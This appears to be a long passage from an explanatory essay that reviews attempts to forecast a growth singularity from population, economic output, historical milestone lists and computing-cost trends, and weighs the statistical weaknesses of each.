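The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth is almost exactly hyperbolic. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, and the paper gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

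The table compares the formula with the actual population. The last column is the yearly growth rate the formula requires, 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For over thirty years the formula's population predictions were too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the actual population was still above the prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. Soon afterwards the predictions became too high, and for early October 2026 the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people.

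The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. It peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, when the formula predicted only 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by an average of 1.7% a year, while the formula predicted more than 2%. The formula therefore stopped fitting in the 1970s, but the population was by then so far above the predicted total that anyone who compared only the totals would have missed this for another twenty years.

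The cause was a fall in birth rates. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted society to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to a little over two children, but they saw no sign of this happening. Women in most of the world have since had fewer children anyway.

The margin of 5.5 years measured how tightly the estimates fix the date if the population follows the curve, which it did not. The paper also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures assume that the formula is correct and measure only how well each ruler could have estimated its constants, so they are not a record of improving forecasts. The formula also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, far longer than the age of the universe. The paper included this figure as a warning that its assumption about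 communication fails in the distant past.

### How Johansen and Sornette reached 2052

The physicists Johansen and Sornette had four more decades of population figures, using United Nations estimates from year 0 to 1998. They also used economic data: the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the same period, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871, and several regional share indices from 1920.

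Their first test used a graph. If a quantity is proportional to some power of the time left before $t_c$, plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of the time left gives a straight line. Drawing the graph requires choosing $t_c$ first, and for population they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three graphs captured the acceleration, but a later date improved the fit to recent centuries and worsened the fit to early ones. The test therefore supports accelerating growth much more strongly than any particular date.

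They had fixed the date $t_c$ in advance because estimating it from so few, such noisy points was "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of date and exponent gave errors that differed by only a few percent. When they let the date vary, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P. They described the date as still not very reliable on this evidence.

To narrow it down, they added a wave to the curve. Write $\tau$ for the time left, $t_c - t$:

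$$p = A + B\tau^{z} + C\tau^{z}\cos(\omega \ln \tau + \phi)$$

The first two terms are the old curve. The third makes the population swing above and below it, in waves that get shorter as $t_c$ approaches. Johansen and Sornette found a value of about 6 for $\omega$, which means the time left until $t_c$ shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 from one peak to the next. A peak 280 years before $t_c$ would be followed by one at 100 years and another at 36. Physicists see such waves in some systems close to breaking point, such as materials about to fail, and Johansen and Sornette had already used them to describe stock market crashes.

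The best fit with waves gave 2056, and the second best gave 2079. They then refitted the curve to seven altered versions of the series. One added the 1999 estimate, and the others dropped a few points from the beginning or end. Counting the original series, seven of the eight versions gave dates consistent with 2052, plus or minus ten years. The exception, which stopped in 1970, gave a significantly different result.

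The ten years therefore show how much the date varies when one formula is fitted to nearly the same data. They do not include the effect of changing the formula, which had already moved the date from 2078 to 2056. The curve with waves has about a quarter of the plain curve's error, but it also has three extra adjustable numbers ($C$, $\omega$ and $\phi$) and was fitted to only a few points. Johansen and Sornette acknowledged that a closer fit does not prove the formula correct.

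They considered it remarkable that the Dow Jones, with some 2,500 monthly prices, gave almost the same date, 2053. However, they rejected all but five of the many possible fits, because the values for the waves fell outside the ranges they expected from earlier crashes. For the economic series, they fitted the logarithm of the quantity rather than the quantity itself, so the date refers to a more extreme kind of growth in share prices than in population.

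The Dow Jones fit predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, more than three years after the end of 2020. It would then have had to rise by 150% in under three years to reach 100,000 on time.

### What a slowdown means for a critical time

Johansen and Sornette knew when they wrote that population growth had been slowing for thirty years. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity, because friction and finite size smooth it out. For example, a coin spinning to rest on a table rolls faster and faster until air drag and contact with the table stop it. They took 2052 as the centre of a change of regime, and the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition. The roughly eighty years between those dates are only about 4% of the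 two thousand years they studied.

They offered several possible versions of the new regime: a severe recession on an exhausted planet, a balance with nature in a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or renewed growth through the settlement of other planets. The range is so wide that almost any large change in the middle of this century would fit. The smoothing argument also makes the theory hard to refute, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown count as support for it.

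Hüsler and Sornette (2014) later examined the slowdown more closely in *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics*. They found that the population grew faster than exponentially until the mid-1960s and more slowly than exponentially after that. In the last decade they studied, growth had settled to roughly exponential, at about 1.0% a year. The population figures since the 1960s therefore can't be used alone to estimate a critical time, and the 2001 date describes only where the earlier growth was heading.

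Growth in economic output has slowed less than population growth. As birth rates fell, incomes rose, and Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Researchers who still look for a date in the historical record have therefore mostly turned from population to output.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) took a series of world output going back two million years and asked whether growth had sped up gradually or in a few jumps. People commonly describe history in terms of jumps, from hunting to farming to industry. Hanson turned this into an equation by adding exponentials together:

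$$Y(t) = c_1\,2^{t/T_1} + c_2\,2^{t/T_2} + c_3\,2^{t/T_3}$$

Each term is a growth mode with a fixed doubling time $T$. The slowest mode starts out much larger than the others, so at first it makes up nearly all of output. The faster second mode eventually overtakes it, and the still faster third mode later overtakes the second. Overall growth speeds up at each transition, even though each mode's doubling time stays the same.

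Hanson's fit is a sum of three exponential growth modes, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Such a sum has no singularity, because it never reaches infinity at a finite date. If there is no fourth mode, growth settles at the industrial rate.

Hanson thought there might well be a fourth growth mode. He used the earlier modes as a sample to estimate when the next one might begin and how fast it might be. He concluded that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century", and that world output might then double in days or weeks. He based the size of this jump on the earlier ones. If output doubles in about 19 years now, growth a hundred times faster would double it in about ten weeks.

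The estimate rests on two transitions, the arrival of farming and of industry. Two examples can show that the growth rate has shifted before, but they can hardly establish how long the gaps between shifts usually are. In his more technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) also points out that the equation has an odd implication, which is that the dynamics behind farming and industry were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but took a very long time to show.

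The sum of modes is an alternative to the hyperbola as a description of the same history. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson also plotted world output against the time left before 2050, on logarithmic scales, and got a reasonably straight line with bumps at the transitions. Hanson could therefore describe two million years of output either with a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2050 or with a sum of modes that gives no such date.

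### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman wanted to know whether those bumps could be chance. Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push growth off course, and because growth depends on the size of the economy, each shock changes everything that follows. In some alternative history the wheel might have appeared a thousand years later. Roodman borrowed methods that financial economists use for share prices and built a model in which, put informally,

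$$\text{growth rate} = sY^{d} + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is world output, $s$ is a constant, $\delta$ is a steady gain or loss that does not depend on size, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock at each moment. The power $d$, which Roodman writes as $B$, has the same role as in the equation for $t_c$, so output in the model can reach infinity at a finite date if $d$ is above zero.

Roodman's data start in 10,000 BC, with four million people each producing $400 a year, and end in 2019, with world output of $73.6 trillion. He estimated $d$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the model's simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047. Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make an explosion possible rather than certain, but in the fitted model the probability that no explosion occurs is only about one in $10^{69}$.

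The 95% range on 2047 is 16 years either way. As with the earlier margins, it applies only if the model has the right form, and other reasonable choices move the date:

- Adding estimates back to one million BC gives 2041.
- Using those estimates and yearly figures since 1950, instead of one per decade, gives 2060.
- Applying the model to population instead of output gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

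Roodman's results also show how much the date depends on recent growth. His preferred series gave a median date of 2031 when he used data only up to 2000, and 2047 when he used data up to 2019. DeLong's series, also cut off at 2000, gave 2022, which has already passed.

In a rough calculation that leaves out random shocks and $\delta$, the time left is 1 divided by the product of $d$ and the growth rate. With $d = 0.55$, a date of 2047, 28 years after 2019, would require output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year. Output had grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000, which puts the date around 2069. The 2047 forecast therefore assumes that growth will return to the long-run curve after falling well below it.

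Roodman tested for this kind of misfit. If his model were right, the observed values would fall evenly across the range of its predictions, with no long runs of high or low results. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the range the model predicted from earlier data, and output since 1990 was consistently low relative to its predictions. He concluded that the industrial revolution was too large and sudden for the model to explain as chance, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the pattern before it.

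Roodman did not expect infinite output either. In one version of his model, economic activity used up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded more broadly that an economy that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable and could rise or fall dramatically. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson takes a more usable date from the model, which gives a 50% chance that yearly growth reaches 30% by 2043. Standard forecasts put yearly growth at about 3% or less.

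### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for growth before the industrial revolution and questioned whether the long acceleration happened at all. He focused on a 1993 paper in which the economist Michael Kremer found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population for a million years. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book written decades earlier.

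Other ancient figures have similar problems. Many economists rely on the world population atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For year 1, McEvedy and Jones preferred a total that fitted the exponential curve they believed population had followed. Anyone who uses that total to find out which curve population followed is partly measuring that belief. Because the belief favoured steady growth, it would tend to hide an acceleration rather than create one.

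Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, which researchers use to roughly estimate a region's past population. The dates show bursts of growth followed by long flat periods or declines, with no clear upward trend in the growth rate. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a single jump explains this at least as well as a hyperbola stretching back to the start of farming.

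In a reply under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. He agreed that population figures between year 1 and 1500 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make any inference about growth rates unreliable. But he thought that discarding them removed only one piece of evidence for gradual acceleration. Growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the figures are better, and a model with three separate exponentials fits that period badly despite having more adjustable parameters. He also noticed that the supposed jumps occur at different times in different regional series, as one would expect if people were picking them out of random variation.

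Roodman raised a different objection in his reply to Garfinkel. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $d$ equals 1, as Kremer found. A singularity requires only that $d$ be above zero, so someone can reject Kremer's hyperbola and still have a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he pointed out that episodes do not rule out a singularity. If another episode made the economy double in days, the next might follow within days, and so on.

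The dispute matters more for whether a date can be predicted at all than for which date it is. Roodman reran his model with the old figures scaled down and then up according to how uncertain they are, and the median date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. Errors in the ancient data therefore barely change the date if acceleration is a lasting feature of human history, but if growth jumped only once, there is no curve to extend and the date is meaningless. Garfinkel shows that the evidence from before 1500 is too weak to decide between these possibilities, and growth since 1960 fits a single jump better than continued acceleration.

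### The missing link from output to people

There is also a causal explanation for the slowdown. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the old feedback loop in four steps: more ideas, more output, more people, and more ideas again. Kremer's model gives the simplest version. Suppose that people are always close to subsistence, so any extra output feeds extra people instead of making anyone richer. Let $L$ be the population and $A$ the level of technology. Each person has some chance of a useful idea, and ideas build on earlier ones, so

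$$\frac{dA}{dt} = bLA$$

The percentage growth rate of technology is therefore $bL$, where $L$ is the population. Because better technology feeds more people, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to that of technology, and so to $L$. This makes $dL/dt$ proportional to $L^2$, which is hyperbolic growth.

The third step no longer holds because of the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. More output now mostly raises incomes rather than population. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while the country became much richer.

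Without that step, the equation has no critical time in any of the following three cases. If the population stops growing, $L$ is constant and technology grows exponentially. If the population grows by a fixed percentage, technology follows a double exponential. If the population is constant and ideas become harder to find as technology advances, technology's percentage growth rate falls.

Research depends on more than people, however. Johansen and Sornette showed that technology and capital can reach infinity together even with a fixed population, if capital contributes enough to research and new ideas do not become too much harder to find. Roodman gives a simple example in which some output is reinvested in every input, including labour. The economy starts with one unit of each input and an output of 1. When technology and all the other inputs double, output quadruples. With four times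 as much to reinvest, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the real economy, labour no longer grows in response to output, and the question is whether another input can replace the additional people.

Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that AI might bring back explosive growth. In his account, slower population growth ended the trend toward a singularity in about 1960, because money could no longer readily be turned into researchers. Industrial machinery had made up for some of the missing people, but it could not invent things. If AI systems could do research, companies could get more researchers by buying more computers. A reader's comment on the essay adds that such systems can copy themselves, so the number of people would no longer be the main limit on growth. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible way for explosive growth to return.

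This would close the loop only if AI could replace people in nearly all of the work that leads to new technology. Otherwise, the work that still needed people would slow the rest. Even if the loop closed, forecasters could not calculate the new date from the old curves, because the curves' constants reflect how quickly people had children and spread ideas in societies of farmers and factory workers. A loop that runs through AI could start only once the systems were able to do the research, and its speed would depend on how fast companies could build chips, power stations and better software.

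## Curves fitted to lists of historical milestones

The fits to population and output cover at most the time since the first humans. Other writers have looked for the same acceleration over billions of years, from the first cells to the Internet. No measured series goes back that far, so they list the dates of major transitions, work out the gap between each event and the next, and plot the gaps against time. If the gaps keep shrinking, a curve through them reaches zero at some date, which is the forecast.

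### The lists of Modis and Panov

Theodore Modis, the physicist who wrote *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, collected 302 events from more than a dozen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list from Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. They run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated together to five years before the present, taken as the year 2000. He acknowledged weaknesses in the data. Boyer had supplied no dates, so Modis added them. Another timeline consisted of Modis's own guesses, and some data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

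Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented a similar list in 2003. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reports that neither man knew of the other's work. Panov listed 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life about four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He turned the gaps between them into rates by dividing 1 by each gap in years, so a gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02 events a year.

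Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence of exponential acceleration, but Modis thinks they show that change is about to slow down.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, fitted a curve to each list. For the Modis list, without the Big Bang, he found

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

where $y$ is the number of milestones per year and $t$ is the year. For Panov's list the constant was 1.886 and the date 2027. In both cases $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, was 0.999.

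The constant of about 2 means that each gap between major transitions is about half the time left before the critical time. Transitions are about a thousand years apart when the critical time is two thousand years away, and about a century apart when it is two hundred years away.

Korotayev reads 2029, the critical time in his formula, as a sign of a turning point, after which global change keeps slowing over the long term. He does not expect a burst of technology that year, although the formula, taken literally, implies about two transitions on the scale of the Industrial Revolution every three years by 2026. He points to von Foerster's hyperbola for world population, which had almost the same critical time and stopped fitting in the 1970s, and he thinks the pace of global change has begun to slow in the same way. The historian Akop Nazaretyan, by contrast, has used such calculations to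 predict a profound break around the middle of the century.

The fitted curve cannot settle this disagreement, because it speeds up all the way to 2029 and so has no turning point. Korotayev's reading depends on the separate evidence that growth in population, output and technology has slowed.

### A made-up list

Suppose that in the year 2000 someone lists events that happened 12,800, 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years earlier. Each event is half as old as the one before, so the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. Write $\tau$ for an event's age in 2000. The next event is $\tau/2$ years old, which makes the gap $\tau/2$, and the rate is

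$$y = \frac{1}{\tau/2} = \frac{2}{\tau} = \frac{2}{2000 - t}$$

This is a perfect hyperbola, with an $R^2$ of 1 and a critical time in 2000. The constant is almost the same as Korotayev's. If someone in 1500 had chosen events of the same ages, the critical time would have been 1500, because it depends entirely on when the list was compiled.

Real lists are less tidy, but they needn't be very tidy to give the same result. All the events are in the past, so the gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the first event's age. Unless the next event follows unusually soon, the gap won't be much shorter either. A list that runs from billions of years ago to the last few decades will therefore lie near a hyperbola that ends at about the present.

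$R^2$ is a poor test of such a fit. The gaps in Modis's list range from six billion years to 45, a factor of more than 100 million, so a curve that gets the rough size of each gap right will account for nearly all of the variation, even if it misses individual gaps badly. Korotayev's formula gives a gap of 1.07 million years after the first stone tools, where the list has 1.65 million, and a gap of 102 million years after the first mammals, where the list has 71 million.

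Nor does $R^2$ single out a date. Refitting Modis's milestones on logarithmic scales, with strictly hyperbolic growth and a critical time chosen in advance, gives these values:

| Critical time | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2045 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 |

The date 2029 fits better than 2000 almost entirely because of the last gap, the 45 years between the 1950 milestone and the Internet in 1995. Without that gap, the best-fitting date is about 2003, close to when Modis compiled the list.

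Modis had made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's fit to US output. He pointed out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a nearly vertical straight line and a nearly horizontal one have a correlation of 1, yet either would describe the other very poorly.

### Memory and merging

People may have a reason to choose events in the same pattern as the made-up list. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber noted that the gaps between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seemed to be shrinking towards zero within a few decades, and asked whether this was a by-product of how people remember the past.

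He developed the idea in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), where he placed the end point around 2040 and counted back from it in human lifetimes, doubling the distance at each step. Writing and the first high civilisations come $2^6$ lifetimes before 2040 and printing in China $2^4$, each with an error of about 10%. This is nearly the same as the made-up list, with the present moved forward by half a lifetime. He then proposed, as a general rule, that human memory and history books give equal space to intervals that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. Important events would then always seem to be speeding up, no matter when the observer lived. He thought this might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets predicting that the end is near.

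Modis has raised the same possibility. In an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he recalled someone telling him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. He wrote that the fading of old events would be enough by itself to explain the pattern. However, in his latest statement, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he gives his most recent milestone as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

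Modis (2025) has since replied to the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people are unlikely to forget the most important events. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for such events to have been forgotten. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about forgetting, but people may still overrate recent events. It also means that the forecasts depend on very few data points.

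A compiler must also decide which events to merge, and this affects the rate as much as the choice of events does. Modis found his clusters with a histogram whose time bins get wider the further back they go. He chose the bins to suit clusters he could see in the data, so he did not simply impose the spacing, but wide bins still merge old events that narrow ones would keep apart. His milestone at 430 million years ago includes the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles, which span more than 200 million years. His milestone at 1950 includes nuclear energy and the structure of DNA. If he had counted the atomic bomb of 1945 and the structure of DNA in 1953 as separate milestones, Korotayev's formula would take the eight-year gap between them and give a critical time of 1961.

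### How independent the lists are

Korotayev also had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. He began to take the lists seriously when he found that nearly the same equation fitted both. The two men had no source in common. Panov's 30 references included 18 works by Russian scientists and nine Western works in Russian translation, while Modis used sources in English. Only one milestone has more or less the same name and date on both lists. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

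This shows convincingly that neither man copied the other, but it is weaker evidence that the hyperbola describes the world. If two lists of different events give the same curve, the curve may depend very little on which events are chosen. The made-up list, which contains no real events, also gives this curve.

The agreement on the date has a simpler explanation. The critical time depends mostly on the last few gaps between events, where the two lists are most alike. Both have a transition in 1950, and their final events are in 1991 and 1995. In Panov's list the last gap is 41 years, and multiplying it by his constant of 1.886 and adding the result to 1950 gives 2027. The two physicists who made the lists may well have been right that the world changed around 1950 and again in the 1990s, but both were looking back from around 2000.

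The calculated date depends more on the method than on the list of milestones. Panov assumed that each phase was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and calculated a critical time of 2004 from his own list. Sergey Grinchenko used a different series and a different method and got 1981. Lists compiled centuries apart would provide a better test, because a date that reflects a real historical pattern should not change with when the list was compiled. The closest example Korotayev cites is from 1909, when the historian Henry Adams got 1921 from one version of his calculation and 2025 from another.

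Another argument is that the pattern has a real cause. Korotayev cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution and the next, about the same factor by which Panov's gaps shrank. If population grows hyperbolically, the time left before the curve reaches infinity falls by the same factor as the population rises, so the gaps between revolutions should shrink by that factor too. The cause would be the feedback in Kremer's model, in which more people produce more ideas.

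Fomin's mechanism could explain the human part of the list without appealing to memory, but not the earlier milestones, which span more than three billion years. It also relies on the same uncertain estimates of ancient populations as the curves fitted to population. The mechanism implies that the acceleration of milestones should have ended when population growth stopped being hyperbolic, which supports Korotayev's reading of the date over Kurzweil's.

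### Modis's logistic curve

Modis starts from the idea that a milestone is more important if it brings more change, or if a longer time passes before the next one. He multiplies the two to get its importance. If all the milestones are equally important, with importance $I$, the change brought by milestone $n$ is

$$\Delta C_n = \frac{I}{\Delta T_n}$$

where $\Delta T_n$ is the gap to the next milestone. This is Korotayev's rate multiplied by a constant. Modis plots it against the milestone's number on the list instead of the year. In the made-up list the rate doubles from each milestone to the next, which is exponential growth when plotted this way. That is why Modis describes as exponential a pattern that Korotayev calls hyperbolic. It still has a critical time, because the shrinking gaps add up to a finite total.

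An alternative that looks the same at first is a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of a logistic:

$$f'(n) = \frac{M\alpha}{\left(1 + e^{-\alpha(n - n_0)}\right)\left(1 + e^{\alpha(n - n_0)}\right)}$$

Here $M$ is the total change there will ever be, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the curve rises and falls, and $n_0$ is where it peaks. Well before the peak, the curve is nearly exponential. Modis found that the two curves fitted his data about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the last point. He called this a weak argument for the bell curve. It is weak because that point is again the 45-year gap after 1950. Counting the microprocessor of the early 1970s as a separate milestone would have removed most of the evidence for a slowdown.

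The assumption of equal importance is also hard to accept. Modis defends it by arguing that every milestone reshaped what followed. But on his newer list, 400,000 years separate fire from the next milestone, and 28 years separate the Internet from AI. His formula therefore implies that the Internet added about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire did.

### The forecasts in 2026

The two curves give very different forecasts, so they are easier to test than most of the dates fitted to history. The table compares forecasts for the milestones after the Internet. The second column applies Korotayev's formula one gap at a time, starting from 1995.

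| Milestone after the Internet | Modis's exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola | Modis's logistic | Modis's 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2011 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2026 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

In a 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that the exponential curve implied three milestones by then and that none had appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he raised the number of missing milestones to five and kept the logistic curve's forecasts of milestones in 2033 and 2078. He suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078.

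*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* also claims that the exponential pattern implies more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. Modis's list has three for that century, if one counts the cluster around 1900, and his latest list has none in 2025. The claim does not quite match his own calculation, in which the exponential reaches infinite change by about 2023. The lack of milestones in 2025 is evidence against the kind of acceleration Modis described, which earlier missing milestones had already made doubtful. It is not evidence against a hyperbola with a slightly later date, such as Korotayev's, which puts no milestone in 2025. But Korotayev's curve required three milestones by the end of 2024, and Modis counts one.

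Modis now dates one milestone, the emergence of AI, to 2023, ten years before his logistic forecast and 14 years after the exponential one. He made a new list of 14 milestones, beginning with fire, from 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited. He moved the date of fire from 325,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens*, to 700,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens*. The logistic still fits, with an $R^2$ of about 0.98, and he concludes that complexity is at its peak and will soon decline.

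By Modis's own measure, the pace of change is the highest ever recorded, even though he predicts a decline. The last gap on his new list is 28 years, compared with 46 for the one before. The fitted peak lies between the Internet and AI, after the last milestone whose gap is known, so the whole decline is an extrapolation. Using his old list, Modis had put the peak in the mid-1990s. The new peak is more than twenty years later, and it would move again if another milestone arrived well before 2050.

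For now, Modis presents the milestones as a rough guide and calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. The test he has set will also depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a milestone. In 2022 he saw none since the Internet, and in 2025 he counted one from 2023.

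## Trends in the performance of technologies

Unlike a list of milestones, the speed of a computer or the price of a solar panel does not depend on which events someone thought important. Some records of such measurements go back more than a century. Researchers have also used them to test forecasts, by extending the early part of a series and comparing the result with the later data.

### The price of computation since 1850

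In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared the computing power of 253 devices, from pencil arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. His unit is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Until the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times faster than that person. By 2006, computers were about two trillion times faster, and the inflation-adjusted price of a given amount of computing had fallen by a factor of seven trillion.

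Nordhaus's statistical test dates a break in the trend to about 1944, and almost all of the fall came after that. The table converts his estimates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 38 months |
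| 1985–95 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

Figures for the price of computing are rough before 1945. The later ones are better, and they don't show steady acceleration. The price fell more and more slowly for forty years, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and then much faster.

A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's trend would have predicted that computing would become a thousand times cheaper by 2017. On Nordhaus's fitted line, this happened in 1994. The forecast would have been wrong by 23 years, despite good data, because the price began to fall faster.

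Kurzweil's fitted curve and Nordhaus's estimates both show computing power per dollar doubling about every 14 months around 2000, but they differ on the earlier history. In Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time shrinks smoothly through the century. Nordhaus finds almost no progress, then a jump in the 1940s, then faster and slower periods. Only Kurzweil's version gives a reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

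### Exponential, or faster

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the two versions against each other in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six long series on data storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six began in the nineteenth century. From each series they kept only the record-breaking machines, so that gaps in the data on ordinary machines would not matter.

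The fitted curve has the same form as Johansen and Sornette's equation for population. It is exponential if the power $d$ is zero and has a critical time if $d$ is positive. In all six series $d$ was positive and statistically significant, so a constant doubling time does not fit the long record.

The singular curve's fit does not establish a critical time. Nagy and his colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, and scored each curve with a penalty for every additional parameter. The broken exponential scored better than the singular curve on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the singular curve on four. The differences were too small to rank the three with any confidence. Even if the singular curve were correct, the errors on its dates would be too large for "any meaningful timing".

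The three curves lie close together over the period with data and then diverge widely. Nagy and colleagues suspected that the broken exponential would forecast poorly, since a trend that has changed once may change again. This criticism is fair but applies to any extrapolation of these series, because the data do not rule out the break.

### Moore's law today

The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. The law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's performance. For a long time the difference hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also used less power, so engineers could double the number on a chip without making it run hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down around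 2004.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 using standard tests of computer processors. Speed on a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, as chips ran into limits on power and heat. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip, so the amount of work a chip could do in parallel kept improving at the old rate until about 2015, when it slowed too. Overall, performance rose about a hundredfold after 2000, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a nearly 3,000-fold increase by 2023.

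Coyle and Hampton concluded that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, partly because of graphics chips and cloud computing, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. This counts against Kurzweil's curve, which requires the doubling time to have dropped to 11 months by 2023.

The number of transistors per square millimetre has grown slowly in recent years. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and reports a density gain of about 15% over the previous generation. Manufacturers still increase the total number of transistors by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025, which joins two chips, has 184 billion transistors. Whether Moore's law still holds depends on whether it refers to the density of the silicon or to the number of transistors in the product.

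### How errors grow with the horizon

A trend that changes pace can still be useful if forecasters know how far it tends to stray. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the cost of technologies in general. Their model treats cost as a random walk with drift. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

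where $\mu$ is the average yearly change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and $n_t$ is a random shock of typical size $K$. The more usual method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat each year's distance from it as noise. A lucky year then has no lasting effect, because the cost is expected back on the line the next year. In the random walk, progress continues from wherever the cost has got to, so the shocks add up.

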